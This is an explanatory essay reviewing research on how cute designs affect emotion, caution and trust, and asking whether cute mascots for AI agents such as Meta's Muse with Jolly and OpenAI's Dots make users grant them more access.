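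One group of people rated how cute the robots were and another rated how much they wanted to protect them, so the team can't tell from the averages whether the people who find a robot cute are the ones who would protect it. If half the raters adore a robot and half can't stand it, for example, its average cuteness will be middling, and the average wish to protect it may be too. The team could check this link for emotions, because the same people rated both their emotions and the robots' cuteness. Individuals felt better about the robots they found cuter and had fewer negative feelings about them, though the link with negative feelings was weaker.

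### Getting closer and wanting to protect

Experimental evidence suggests that baby-like features make people want to look after a baby. Glocker and colleagues showed their altered baby faces to another 44 students and asked how much they wanted to take care of each baby. Women and men both gave the lowest ratings to babies with reduced features. Women wanted to care for babies with exaggerated features more than for unaltered ones, but men did not, even though men in the other group had found the exaggerated faces cuter. Finding a baby cuter apparently does not always make people want to care for it more.

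The best behavioral evidence on machines comes from an experiment by Feng and colleagues, which Perugia and colleagues describe. A camera recorded people as they played with each of five faceless robotic plush toys for a minute. A baby-like shape and a childish voice led to more caregiving and less unsupportive behavior, but these effects shrank as the toys became more realistic.

Researchers have also tried to measure the urge to approach before people act on it. In *Women Approach Cute Objects but Avoid Cute Adult Female Faces*, Kuraguchi, Fujimoto and Taniguchi (2024) had 12 women and 12 men look at pictures while standing on a games console's balance board, which recorded how they shifted their weight. The women leaned slightly towards babies, regardless of how cute they found them. The cuter the animal, plant or food, the further they leaned towards it, but only for the first five seconds.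 They leaned back from the faces of adult women, and did so more when the face was cuter (a correlation of −0.70). The men showed no pattern.

Kuraguchi and colleagues suggest that the women may have seen the cute adults as rivals. That is a guess about only twelve women, but the result is a reason not to assume that anything cute draws people nearer. The lean towards animals and objects, which lasted only seconds, is probably the closest comparison to how people respond to a character on a screen.

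The effect of cuteness also depends on the purpose of the interaction. Perugia and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues in which people were more willing to interact with a cute service robot for entertainment or friendly conversation. Cuteness made no difference for financial advice or car repairs. Letting software answer your mail is presumably closer to taking financial advice than to chatting.

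### Whether the sense of threat falls

Researchers have studied the fall in fear less than any other step in this chain. Perugia and colleagues did not ask anyone whether a robot was frightening, but they cite an experiment by Berque and colleagues in which people judged virtual robots with baby-like features to be less intimidating and more approachable than others. This is direct evidence, though only of people's opinions about robots that could not do anything to them.

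More worryingly, a cute character can weaken a health warning. Ihara and Nittono's review describes an experiment by Xiang and Park in which some people saw a warning about a virus illustrated with a cute, human-like version of it. They perceived less risk and were less inclined to follow the advice than people who saw other versions, though the virus was equally dangerous in each case. Like Pluto-kun, the smiling plutonium boy, the cute figure represented the hazard itself. In a further experiment, adding the slogan "Let's crush it!" to the cute virus made people more willing to comply, so the words beside a character can change its effect.

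Measurements of the body give less support to the idea that cute things calm people. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they feel threatened, and Löwenbrück and Hess used this startle reflex to test reactions to children's faces. How baby-like the face was made no significant difference to the reflex. According to Ihara and Nittono, three other papers found no change in the muscle people use to frown. Sherman, Haidt and Coan found no difference in heart rate or sweating between people looking at puppies and kittens and people looking at grown dogs and cats. A brain-imaging study by Bos and colleagues found more activity in the amygdala when people looked at less cute babies, but the amygdala responds to many things that matter to a person besides threats, so the extra activity may not have been fear.

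These experiments were not designed to detect a drop in fear, and most could not have detected a large one because hardly anyone is afraid of a baby or a spaniel. A proper test would start with something people find threatening and gradually make it cuter.

Holtfrerich and colleagues measured how quickly people spotted animals in a set of pictures. People found the young of harmless species, such as goats and dogs, faster than the adults. With polar bears and lions, which can be dangerous, they found the adults faster, so visible danger took priority over cuteness.

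An AI agent doesn't look dangerous the way a large industrial robot does, so a cute character has no threatening appearance to soften. A person who hesitates to connect an agent to their email is afraid because of something they know or suspect about software. The virus experiment suggests that a cute picture can weaken this kind of fear too. It is a single result about a different subject, but it is the most relevant one available.

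### Kittens, tweezers and careful work

*The Power of Kawaii* (Nittono, Fukushima and colleagues, 2012) reports that people became more careful after seeing pictures of baby animals, which suggests that cute things do more than relax people. In the first experiment, 48 Japanese students played a children's game in which they used tweezers to lift 14 small pieces out of a toy patient's body without touching the edges of the holes. During a break, the experimenters asked them to help choose pictures for another study by ranking seven photographs. Half the students ranked puppies and kittens, and the other half ranked grown dogs and cats. When everyone played again, those who had seen the baby animals improved their score by about 44% and took 12% longer, while the others improved by about 12% and took no longer than before.

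The team then tested whether the students had become gentler because they were handling a patient, or had simply slowed down. They gave 48 other students three minutes to count how often a particular digit appeared in each block of digits, a task that involved no patient and rewarded speed. Students who looked at puppies and kittens during the break got 16% more answers right than before. Those who looked at adult animals, or at pictures of steak, pasta and sushi, improved by only about 1%. The students found the food pictures more pleasant than the baby animals, so a good mood cannot explain the result.

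In the third experiment, 36 students looked at large letters made up of small ones, such as a big F made of little Hs, and pressed a key to report whether an H or a T was present. People usually notice the large letter first. After the students saw pictures of baby animals, this advantage for the large letter shrank, while their overall speed stayed the same. Nittono and colleagues concluded that cute pictures narrow attention, so that people take in details better relative to the whole. The statistical evidence for this experiment was weaker than for the other two.

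Narrow attention helps people use tweezers or search rows of digits, but it might not help them decide whether to trust an assistant. A user whose attention has narrowed could catch a misspelled name in a draft but fail to ask why the assistant was writing to that person. Nittono and colleagues say that cute pictures may make people worse at tasks that need a broad view. Álvarez-San Millán and colleagues later reported that both cute and threatening pictures narrow attention, which suggests that narrowing has little to do with feeling safe.

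People's feelings affect what they attend to. Nittono and colleagues discuss an experiment by Griskevicius and colleagues in which people felt one of several positive emotions and then read an argument. Those who felt nurturant love, the concern people have for babies and young animals, were harder to persuade with weak arguments, while those who felt amusement or enthusiasm were easier to persuade. Griskevicius and colleagues explain that nurturant love makes people attend closely to the needs of those they care for and watch for threats to them.

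If this holds for software, a baby-like assistant might make its users more critical readers, while a playful one, whose charm is closer to amusement, might make them more gullible. No one has tested that. But protective people watch for outside threats, as a parent at the roadside watches the traffic and does not suspect the baby. A user who feels protective towards an assistant may therefore be alert to strangers trying to trick it and still not consider that the assistant itself might be mistaken.

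Other experiments on carefulness have had mixed results. Sherman, Haidt and Coan first found the improvement with tweezers in 2009, and Yoshikawa, Nittono and Masaki found it again in 2020 with 28 students. Yoshikawa and Masaki then tested basketball free throws and found that pictures of baby animals helped men but not women. Ihara and Nittono also cite a study by Finkbeiner and colleagues in which puppies made no difference to sustained attention.

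The strongest evidence against a general effect comes from two larger online experiments whose methods the researchers registered in advance. In *Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks*, Ziv and Fox (2022) had 98 people do two quick tasks before and after seeing pictures of pets. In one, they had to press the key for "right" even when that word appeared on the left. In the other, they switched between sorting shapes by color and by form. People who saw puppies and kittens became no faster or more accurate than those who saw grown animals.

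That experiment was limited because participants found the puppies and kittens only slightly cuter than the grown animals (4.1 against 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 5). There was weak evidence that the pictures had helped pet owners. Fox and Ziv (2022), in *The effects of viewing cute images*, followed up with 164 people, about half of them dog owners, and chose pictures that differed much more in cuteness (4.2 against 2.7). The puppies again had no effect, even on dog owners.

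The experiments with tweezers and digits used different tasks from the online experiments, where participants got so many answers right from the start that they had little room to improve. So cute pictures may well steady people's hands, and perhaps help them search for details, without making them more careful in general. The tweezers and digits experiments also had only 16 to 24 people in each group, so large effects like 44% are hard to trust.

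These studies don't establish whether a cute assistant makes its users less vigilant. Perugia and colleagues counted "alert" among the negative emotions, which people felt less towards cuter robots. The researchers did not report alertness separately, but the result at least fits the idea that people are less on guard with a cute machine. In the experiments on carefulness, by contrast, people looked at a kitten and then turned to something else. With an assistant, the cute character represents the thing that needs checking, so people might be careful about everything except the assistant.

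### Eerie robots and different viewers

Adding more baby-like features does not always make a machine more appealing. Perugia and colleagues cite research by Chen and Jia suggesting that too many of these features on a very lifelike robot may produce something like the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a figure that looks almost alive. They also quote the scholar Joel Gn, who argues that cute robots need simple, stylised bodies without the human features that might cause disgust or terror. The ratings of the 251 robots fit this loosely. People found younger-looking robots cuter (cuteness had a correlation of −0.64 with perceived age), but how human the robots looked made no difference. If Gn is right, a round blob on a phone is much less likely to look eerie than a realistic talking child.

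Cultures differ less in what they find cute than in how cuteness affects them. The ratings of baby-like objects were similar in Japan and the United States, and Ihara and Nittono report that both Japanese and Italian participants wanted to approach and smile at babies, whatever the babies' ethnicity. But cute packaging on an insect snack improved the mood of French participants and not of Colombian ones. In one experiment, pictures of farm animals altered to look cuter reduced appetite for meat among Americans but not Norwegians.

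Cute images can also affect people differently. In a study by Li and Yan, men took more risks with investments and gambling after looking at cute pictures, whereas women became more cautious. If that applied to software, the same character could make one user more willing to grant access and another more hesitant.

In the robot surveys, people who treated technology as having a mind of its own found the robots cuter than others did and were keener to look after them, but they also reported more negative emotion. Seeing a mind in a robot seems to make it both more lovable and more disturbing. Perugia and colleagues are most concerned about children and people with dementia, who are more likely to see robots this way and less likely to know what a robot can do.

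## Cute characters for AI assistants, from Clippy to Jolly and Dots

The people in the robot surveys only judged photographs of robots, but people who use software with a character attached soon find out whether the software helps. Microsoft's Clippy, the best-known early example, became a joke because users found it unhelpful.

### From Clippy to Codex Pets

Clippy, an animated paperclip with large eyes and lively eyebrows, appeared in Microsoft's Office 97. It monitored what people did and offered help, so anyone who began a document with "Dear" was likely to see it pop up with advice on writing a letter. Many users found it more annoying than helpful, as Sataua (2026) recalls in the Fortune article *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*. It interrupted them, often guessed wrongly what they wanted, and kept no record of what they already knew, so an experienced secretary got the same offers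 as a beginner. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and later removed it from Office.

Clippy got in users' way, and a cuter design would not have changed that. Users judged it by its work despite its friendly face, which was easy because its mistakes did little harm and happened in front of them.

In October 2025 Microsoft tried again with Mico, a floating blob whose face changes color and expression while people talk to Copilot, the company's AI assistant. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) calls Mico a failure in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, though this is his opinion and not a usage figure. In *From Microsoft Mico to Apple's Little Finder Guy*, Niall and John (2026) argue that a brand needs more than a cute mascot, and that designers should approach creating one as if they were hiring a person.

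Anthropic's mascot, Clawd, came about more casually. In 2024 an employee, Sam McAllister, used the company's AI model, Claude, to code an orange crab in the blocky style of old video games, then used the crab in product demonstrations. According to 凤凰网's *AI越来越让人害怕，科技公司为什么突然集体开始“卖萌”？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal article, developers liked the crab and it became the mascot of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic gives out Clawd merchandise at developer events but does not use the character in marketing to consumers. One Etsy seller was asking $148.23 for an unofficial plush version about 24 centimetres tall. Clawd's fans write software and can check Claude Code's work themselves, so the crab probably did little to win their trust.

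OpenAI's Codex Pets are small animated companions that show what Codex, the company's programming agent, is doing. Users can generate their own with AI. Developments Today's *OpenAI turns agent status into a visible desktop layer* contrasts Clippy, which tried to guess what the user wanted, with a pet, which displays the state of an agent the user has already set to work. Users can glance at the pet and go back to what they were doing. Displaying a program's state leaves much less room for error than guessing a person's intentions.

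### Muse and Jolly

Meta's agent, Muse, grew out of a weekend experiment in early 2026. Nat Friedman, a leader of Meta's AI work, suggested that Mona Sarantakos, now Muse's product lead, try OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Sarantakos connected it to an email account, a calendar and a home automation system. By Monday morning, with very little instruction, it had turned the children's school notices into a briefing for the week. 凤凰网's *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026), which reports a podcast interview with Sarantakos, says that Meta then spent seven months on a version for ordinary consumers. This version had to be much safer and easier to set up, and the team had a saying, "Trust is a must".

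Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. It can send an email, book travel or work towards a longer-term goal, such as setting up a business. Meta's *Introducing Muse* adds that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, for instance to sell a car for more or lower a bill. It keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes unprompted suggestions, such as a grocery list based on a recipe video the user saved on Instagram.

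Users choose which apps Muse connects to, and whether it may only read their mail or also send messages. Muse runs on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, where a second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sending an email or buying something, and can pay with a one-time card number to hide the real card details. These are Meta's claims about its own product, which later had privacy failures. Still, a new user needs this kind of information to decide how far to trust the agent, and Meta can provide it without a mascot.

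Muse launched without a cute character. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported at the time that users could name their agent, create an avatar for it and set how it communicated. Within weeks, Meta added Jolly, a fuzzy, egg-shaped character with rosy cheeks. Jolly's plump body, soft surface and round cheeks are all on Lorenz's list of baby-like features. Users can customise the character. On 5 November, Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced a voice and "expressive avatars" for the app.

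Jolly also became well known outside the app. In late September, a life-size Jolly danced with the audience at Connect, Meta's annual conference. The character then appeared in television commercials and on billboards in New York and San Francisco. Online advertisements showed it as a fitness assistant in a headband and sports clothes, or wearing headphones to help with shopping. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted Jolly memes. Spotify and GitHub drew their own versions of the character to announce that their services worked with Muse.

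Meta has said little about why it designed Jolly this way, and did not answer Fortune's questions about it. According to 凤凰网, people inside the company had argued over whether to keep the character. By November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and about a quarter of its users used it every day. It is unclear how much Jolly contributed to this. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, notes that Muse topped the download charts in its early days, when Jolly was new or had not yet arrived, and that Meta could offer it to an existing audience of billions.

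### A character on a keychain

Meta ended its Connect keynote on 23 September by unveiling the Muse Charm, a device for talking to the Muse agent. It is small enough for a keychain, and touching its fingerprint sensor wakes the agent. *Meta Unveils Muse Charm, a Tiny AI Gadget Inspired by Tamagotchi* (Blake, 2026) compares it to the 1990s Japanese toy, whose owners had to feed a digital pet and clean up after it. Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) describes it as the first product of a studio that two former Apple designers, Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino, built at Meta.

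GadgetBond's *Meta launches Muse Charm, a $299 pocket AI companion* (2026) lists the device's two-inch screen, two cameras, 5G connection and battery life of up to 24 hours. In one picture, the device hangs from someone's trousers while the character on its screen sits at a laptop. According to Meta's product page, the character listens after a single press, and buyers can choose its name, look and voice. Other pictures show the Charm taking meeting notes, offering to book a cheaper flight to Rome, and reminding its owner to leave for a birthday party and bring the cake.

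A Tamagotchi needed its owner's care, and some children grieved when theirs died. The Charm resembles that kind of toy, but its character looks after the owner. If its appearance makes people want to care for it as they would for something small and helpless, that wish will be badly misplaced, because the device has cameras, can record the owner's colleagues and may have access to the owner's mail.

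### Dots

OpenAI unveiled Dots on 29 September at DevDay, its developer conference in San Francisco. On stage it showed pink, blue, green, yellow and purple characters with names such as Iggy, Felipe, Jojo, Todd and Alfred. Some wear berets, bow ties or glasses. Forlini (2026) mentions green ones that look like frogs in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. Users can name their Dot and choose its shape, color and accessories, or style it as a plain colorful letter O or a Codex Pet. They can also start work without picking a character or a name.

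The Dots lean more towards whimsical cuteness, because a beret on a colored blob is funny, while Jolly, with its cheeks, leans towards the baby-like kind. But both products let users change the look, so two people with the same agent may see different kinds of cuteness.

Each Dot runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own computer in the cloud. Users give it a goal and set limits on what it may do alone. It can research a subject, analyse data, prepare documents or build software, and it contacts the user when something needs attention. People can write to it in ChatGPT, by text message, or through Slack and Microsoft Teams. A Dot asks before sensitive actions such as changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software. OpenAI at first offered Dots to paying professional and business customers, one per user, outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the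 United Kingdom. Forlini suggests that strict privacy laws may be the reason for excluding those places, since a Dot remembers past conversations and is likely to collect a great deal of data.

*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes meeting one of these characters, which Voorhees named Puck after the mischievous sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Puck began with access only to its own virtual computer and asked for permission to use other tools as tasks required them. Voorhees found the requests natural and well paced, and writes that they "allowed me to get comfortable with expanding what I let Puck do".

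There is a good case for this design. Someone who grants access in stages can see how the agent handles small tasks before trusting it with bigger ones, and each request comes with a task that explains it. Voorhees could also check a list of Puck's recent activity. But people could also grow comfortable just because they have already said yes to a pleasant character several times. We can't tell from Voorhees' account how much the pacing of the requests, the character and Puck's good work each mattered. Voorhees also writes about technology for a living, and is better placed than most users to judge that work.

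### Approachable, distinct and busy

OpenAI has explained its design more fully than Meta has. Its team worked with outside partners and tried abstract shapes, recognisable objects and various materials and textures. It told Fortune that it wanted something approachable that wouldn't get in the way of work, which sounds like a lesson from Clippy. Distinct names and looks help people tell agents apart, particularly when several share a workspace, and animated cues show when an agent is working.

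When four colleagues each have an agent working in the same document, they need to tell the agents apart so that anyone who finds a mistake knows whose agent made it. A user with a single Dot doesn't have this problem, although OpenAI plans teams of Dots. The working signal is also useful because it shows that the agent is busy rather than frozen, but it shows little about what the agent is doing. For example, a character typing at a laptop could be writing to the user's sister or to a scammer.

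Neither function requires cuteness. Four colored squares with names would distinguish four agents, and a moving line would show that one was busy. Users may look more often at a character they like, or find its movements easier to read, but OpenAI has given no evidence that they do. Of the three reasons, only approachability directly calls for a cute face, and it also bears most on trust.

Designers and marketers argue for approachability more enthusiastically. Kevin Walker, chief creative officer of the animation studio Buck, connects the new mascots to people's habit of seeing faces in everything. In *AI needs mascots and only humans can make them*, he presents them as a way to make AI friendlier and easier to interact with. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Fortune that a character makes an abstract technology easier to talk about, because people would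 rather mention their Roomba than their "autonomous robotic vacuum".

Joseph also sees the risk that people who find a character cute and friendly may conclude that the agent is safe, trustworthy and easy to use before they have had much chance to judge its work. A designer can reasonably promise ease of use with a friendly picture, because a user who is wrong about that loses a few minutes, but a user who is wrong about safety may lose much more.

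### Marketing to a worried public

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and is a prominent critic of the AI industry, doesn't believe the mascots have much to do with using the product. "It's entirely marketing," he told Fortune, adding that a mascot exists so that articles will say Meta has given AI a cute face. Sataua admits that the Fortune piece is one such article.

The brand consultant Allen Adamson also sees the characters as marketing, but thinks they work by reducing fear. In 凤凰网's account of the Wall Street Journal article, he says that people are increasingly afraid of AI, but that it is hard to be afraid of something cute and easier to trust something that looks friendly. Giving the character a name brings people closer to the product. Cheryl Berman, who worked on advertising for Ronald McDonald and Tony the Tiger, says a character helps a brand stand out among similar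 products. *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (Lee, 2026) quotes the Journal as saying that the aim is to make assistants "a little more approachable, distinct and trustworthy".

Zitron's reading fits the dancing Jolly, the billboards and the memes. It fits less well with a Dot that shows users when it is working, or with OpenAI's decision to make the character optional. Adamson's reading depends on cuteness reducing fear, for which the evidence is thin. If Zitron is right, Jolly mainly affects how many people hear of Muse, whereas Adamson's reading implies that it also affects what they allow Muse to do. Meta and OpenAI could test this by randomly giving new users a character or a plain symbol and comparing how much access they grant, but neither company seems to have published such a test.

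Polls show that many people fear AI. When Morning Consult polled 1,300 consumers online for the Journal, more than half agreed that AI poses an existential threat to society, and nearly 70% worried about AI replacing jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which appeared the day after OpenAI launched Dots, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. They were even more worried about people using AI to harm others, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. AI companies have been spending heavily to improve public opinion. The advertising tracker MediaRadar estimates that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and others have spent $936 million on promoting AI products in the United States since 2023, more than half of it in the first eight months of 2026.

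A mascot cannot make anybody's job more secure. Meta's page for the Charm even has the slogan "You went to lunch. It went to work," which might not reassure an office worker who fears being replaced. Worries about jobs and human survival also don't help a person decide whether to let Muse read their mail. It can be right to let an agent sort newsletters and wrong to let it reply to the bank, whether a person thinks AI may one day destroy humanity or finds the idea absurd.

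In a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72% of respondents said they would not share their card details, and only 31% said they would leave shopping to an AI agent even if it understood their taste. Muse's one-time card numbers reduce the risk of sharing card details, while Jolly can only change how people feel about it. If Jolly makes people dread AI less in general, and they become less cautious about their mail and money as a result, that change will have nothing to do with how safe the agent is.

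### What changes when the mascot does the work

People who fear the police fear a particular institution with known powers, such as watching them or holding them without charge. Fear of AI is more diffuse. It includes fear of the companies, of technology that does not exist yet, and of what criminals will do with AI. Jolly stands for a single product, so someone it reassures may feel better about dangers for which Muse is only partly responsible, or not responsible at all.

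People can refuse Muse and Dots, unlike the police. This makes the AI mascots less worrying in one way, because a suspicious person can simply not install the app. But the Tokyo police have the same powers over a resident whether or not the resident likes Pipo-kun, while an agent can't read a person's mail until that person lets it. A character that makes people less wary can therefore change how much power the agent has over them, as well as how they feel about it. The choice also belongs only to the user, and friends and colleagues whose messages are in the user's inbox have not agreed to anything and may never see the character.

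The Tokyo police keep Pipo-kun off their summonses, but a user gives orders to a Dot and gets the results back from it, and the Dot is present when the agent asks to use another tool. Jolly is both a mascot on a billboard and the face of the agent that someone has connected to their calendar. Azhar (2026) points out in *Your agent, whose interests?* that agents like Muse, if they work, end up between people and everything they buy, which may create a conflict of interest. Pipo-kun's name comes partly from the word "police", but someone who has renamed and redressed their Jolly sees a character of their own, with little in it to remind them of Meta.

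An advantage of dealing with the character directly is that users can judge it by its work. Residents learn almost nothing about police conduct from Pipo-kun, but a Dot that keeps booking the wrong flights will lose its user's confidence, as Clippy did. However, the user has to notice the mistakes. Clippy made its mistakes on the screen while people were typing, whereas Muse and Dots do much of their work in the background, and a user who likes the character may see no reason to read the record of what it did.

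## Whether people trust cute agents more

An agent may ask for access before its user has seen much of its work, so it matters whether a cute character makes people trust it more. Some researchers asked whether people believed a cute machine meant well, while others asked whether people believed it could do its job or wanted to use it. A few observed what people did.

### A survey of people who already had an assistant

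In *The role of cuteness on consumer attachment to artificial intelligence agents*, Yim, Cui and Walsh (2023) surveyed people who used AI agents, three years before Muse and Dots appeared. They first tested a set of questions about attachment, the emotional bond a user feels with an agent. In the main survey, users who found their agent cuter were more attached to it, whether they saw its cuteness as baby-schema or whimsical. According to Yim and colleagues, this is because users see a cute agent as more trustworthy. The more attached users also reported more satisfaction and commitment, used their agents more often, and were more inclined to buy what the agents recommended.

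In this explanation, trust means believing that the agent is benevolent, which is close to warmth. The answers about buying are closer to reliance, since someone who follows an agent's recommendation lets it influence their spending. But these were survey answers, and nobody counted purchases.

The researchers used structural equation modelling, which has the same weakness as the path analysis of the 251 robots. In both methods, the direction of each effect, for instance from cuteness to trust, comes from the researchers' theory and not from the data.

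Yim and colleagues write that both kinds of cuteness "drive consumers to develop stronger attachments". But a survey of existing users could give the same results even if cuteness had no such effect. Trust might come first, because people often find the things they are fond of cute. A user whose assistant has worked well for two years may therefore call it cuter. Or some respondents may like gadgets in general and give their assistant high marks for cuteness, trustworthiness and everything else.

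The survey also leaves out people who gave up on their assistant. Suppose 100 people try a cute assistant and 100 try a plain one, and half of each group come to trust theirs and keep it. Of the 50 who distrust the plain assistant, 40 keep it to set timers. Of the 50 who distrust the cute one, only 10 keep it, because the character annoys them. In a survey of the remaining users, 83% of the cute assistant's users (50 out of 60) would say they trust it, compared with 56% of the plain one's (50 out of 90), even though the character did not make people more trusting.

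Researchers can avoid these problems in an experiment by deciding who sees which character and tracking who drops out. Much of the experimental work uses pictures of robots, perhaps because participants don't have to give up an assistant to look at them.

### Robots with baby faces

Chen and Jia, whose work Perugia and colleagues cite, showed 98 people online pictures of the heads of 99 real robots. Each person rated how baby-like, how cute or how trustworthy the robots looked, from 0 to 100. No one rated more than one of these qualities, so one person's liking for a robot could not affect all three ratings. Those rating trustworthiness were asked to imagine wanting help in a place such as a shopping mall, and to say how credible the robot seemed.

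Robots looked more trustworthy when they were more baby-like (a correlation of 0.48) and when their faces seemed to express a more positive emotion (0.54). Cuter robots also looked more trustworthy, but the correlation was weaker (0.34). When Chen and Jia used all three to predict how trustworthy a robot looked, baby-likeness and emotion both improved the prediction, but cuteness did not reliably improve it further. A designer who only wants a robot to look trustworthy might therefore do as well by giving it a pleasant expression as by making it cute.

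In their second experiment, they altered the faces of five robots, much as Glocker and colleagues had altered photographs of babies. They made a more baby-like and a less baby-like version of each, and 175 people rated all fifteen faces. The average score for trustworthiness was 4.82 for the more baby-like faces, 4.78 for the originals and 4.68 for the less baby-like ones. Only the less baby-like faces differed reliably from the others, and the difference was small.

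The choice of robot mattered much more. Pepper, a white humanoid made by SoftBank, averaged 5.21 and RoboThespian, another humanoid, averaged 4.46, a gap more than five times as large as the one between the most and least baby-like faces. Extra baby features also affected robots differently, which an average over all of them doesn't show. They raised Pepper's score from 5.17 to 5.54 but lowered the score of Flobi, whose designers had already based it on a little girl, from 4.61 to 4.29.

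The measure of cuteness in this second experiment was odd. Chen and Jia averaged ratings of how likeable, friendly, kind, pleasant and nice each robot looked, and none of these asks whether it looked cute. The result is closer to a measure of warmth. On that measure the more baby-like faces scored 4.77 and the less baby-like ones 4.67, so even the gain in warmth was small. (They describe a scale from 1 to 5, but several averages are above 5, so the scale must have been longer.)

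Song, Luximon and Luximon, in *The effect of facial features on facial anthropomorphic trustworthiness in social robots*, focused on the size and position of a robot's eyes and mouth. In their experiment with 270 people, baby-like faces again looked more trustworthy. Like Chen and Jia, they measured the first impressions of people who had never dealt with the robot.

Berque, Chiba and colleagues, in *Cross-cultural Design and Evaluation of Robot Prototypes based on Kawaii (Cute) Attributes*, found no such link with trust. Students in Japan and the United States designed eight pairs of virtual robots to work on a campus or in a train station, such as mobile vending machines that offer people drinks. The robots in each pair differed in one feature, for example shape, height or sound. Then 81 students from the two countries watched a roughly 15-second video of each pair and compared the robots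 on ten adjectives, including "cute", "scary" and "trustworthy".

The students mostly preferred to be around the cuter robot. For example, 63 found a round floor cleaner cuter than a square one, and 7 disagreed. Fifty would rather be around the round one, and 11 the square one. But the robot rated cuter was not always the one students wanted to be around. Sixty-six thought a trash collector with an elephant's face was cuter than one with no face, but only 45 preferred to be with it. In a pair that differed only in the sound the robots made as they rolled, more students found the robot with the harsher sound cuter, but more preferred to be around the one with the smoother sound.

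Many students saw no difference in trustworthiness within the pairs, and their answers did not seem to be related to cuteness. Berque and colleagues suggest that trust depends more on a relationship and may need more context than a short video can give. They left detailed analysis of the other adjectives, including "scary", for later, so it is hard to judge how much less intimidating the cuter robots were, although Perugia and colleagues list reduced intimidation among the results. A follow-up by Laohakangvalvit, Sripian and colleagues (2023), *Cross-Cultural Affective Evaluation of Kawaii Robots in Virtual Spaces*, reports that rounder, shorter and more animal-like robots tended to seem more approachable, comfortable and soft. It does not mention trustworthiness among the impressions that improved.

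These experiments may contradict each other less than they seem to. Chen and Jia, like Song and colleagues, showed people faces, which people often use to guess a stranger's character. Many of the robots in the videos differed only in body shape, and a round vending machine gives viewers much less to judge by. Chen and Jia also had people imagine asking the robot for help, a situation in which trust mattered, while Berque and colleagues only asked which robot was more trustworthy.

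The way people answered also affects whether a small difference shows up. Chen and Jia could detect a gap of 0.14 points because 175 people scored every face separately. If the same people had compared two of those faces and had "about the same" as an option, most of them probably would have chosen it. Both sets of results are consistent with baby-like features having a small effect on trust, but not a large one, which would have shown up in the videos.

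### First interest and later use

People can be keen to try something without trusting it much. Perugia and colleagues quote comments on the launch video for Eilik, a baby-like robot. One viewer wrote three times that they didn't need one, then wrote in capital letters that they did. Perugia and colleagues also describe a study by Maeiro and colleagues of service robots in the travel industry, in which cuteness affected people's initial interest in the robots but did not lead people to accept them. Both interest and long-term acceptance depended on how useful people thought the robots were and how well they expected them to perform.

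This fits what happened to several cute robots on the market. Perugia and colleagues mention Jibo, Kuri and the robots made by Anki, which all failed commercially despite their charm. These failures are weak evidence, since plain products often fail too and companies run out of money for many reasons, but they do show that a very appealing robot can still fail to find a lasting place in people's homes.

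*Adorable interactions* (2024) is about voice assistants, which are closer to today's AI agents. In the study, 284 people who had used a voice assistant each watched a video of one of three smart speakers, chosen at random. The speakers had the same functions, but one was plain, one had a pair of eyes, and one looked like a cat, with ears and round eyes. The cuter people found the speaker, the more they intended to use it. People who rated the speaker's cuteness one standard deviation above average scored about 0.63 standard deviations higher on intention to use.

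Random assignment would have let the researchers directly compare how many people wanted the plain speaker and how many wanted the cat. They used the three groups to check that people saw the speakers as differing in cuteness, but their main analysis related each person's cuteness rating to that person's intention to use the speaker. This has the same problem as the survey of existing users, because someone who likes a speaker for any reason may both call it cute and say they would use it. The researchers warn that the correlations may be spurious. Their volunteers were also mostly young and already interested in voice assistants.

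The researchers also asked people how risky they thought the assistant was, and report that cuteness made less difference to those who saw more risk. They suggest that people worried about privacy or failures may see a cute product as silly or less capable. If so, a cute character has less influence on the users who are most aware of what could go wrong, and more on those who haven't thought about it but may face the same risks. The result needs checking, though, because the paper's coefficients are positive, which would normally mean that cuteness made more difference to people who saw more risk.

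Neither study involved software acting on someone's behalf. People's interest in a cute speaker may not carry over to an agent that pays bills, just as cuteness made no difference to financial advice in Guo and colleagues' work on service robots.

### What people do when something is at stake

Mathur and Reichling used an investment game in which people could gain or lose real money depending on how far they trusted a robot, and found that subtle social cues in the robot's face affected people's trust. The game is a better test than asking people to rate a face, because they can call a robot trustworthy without much thought when they have no money at stake. Mathur and Reichling weren't studying cuteness, but the same game would work with a cute robot and a plain one. It would also show whether people who call the cute robot trustworthy risk more money on it.

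Studies of how people behave with cute machines don't always measure whether people rely on them. Feng and colleagues counted caregiving towards robotic plush toys, but someone who comforts a toy is not relying on it. Natarajan and Gombolay studied whether people complied with a robot, which is closer to what matters for an AI agent. The best predictors of trust and compliance were how human-like the robot was and how it behaved, but a user of a new agent has not yet seen how it behaves.

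For an assistant that writes email, a good measure of trust would be how often people send a draft without reading it, particularly when the draft contains a mistake. Another would be how often they accept a wrong answer that they could easily have checked. Researchers could count both without asking anyone about trust. These measures would also separate people who rely on the assistant because it is good from those who have stopped checking its work.

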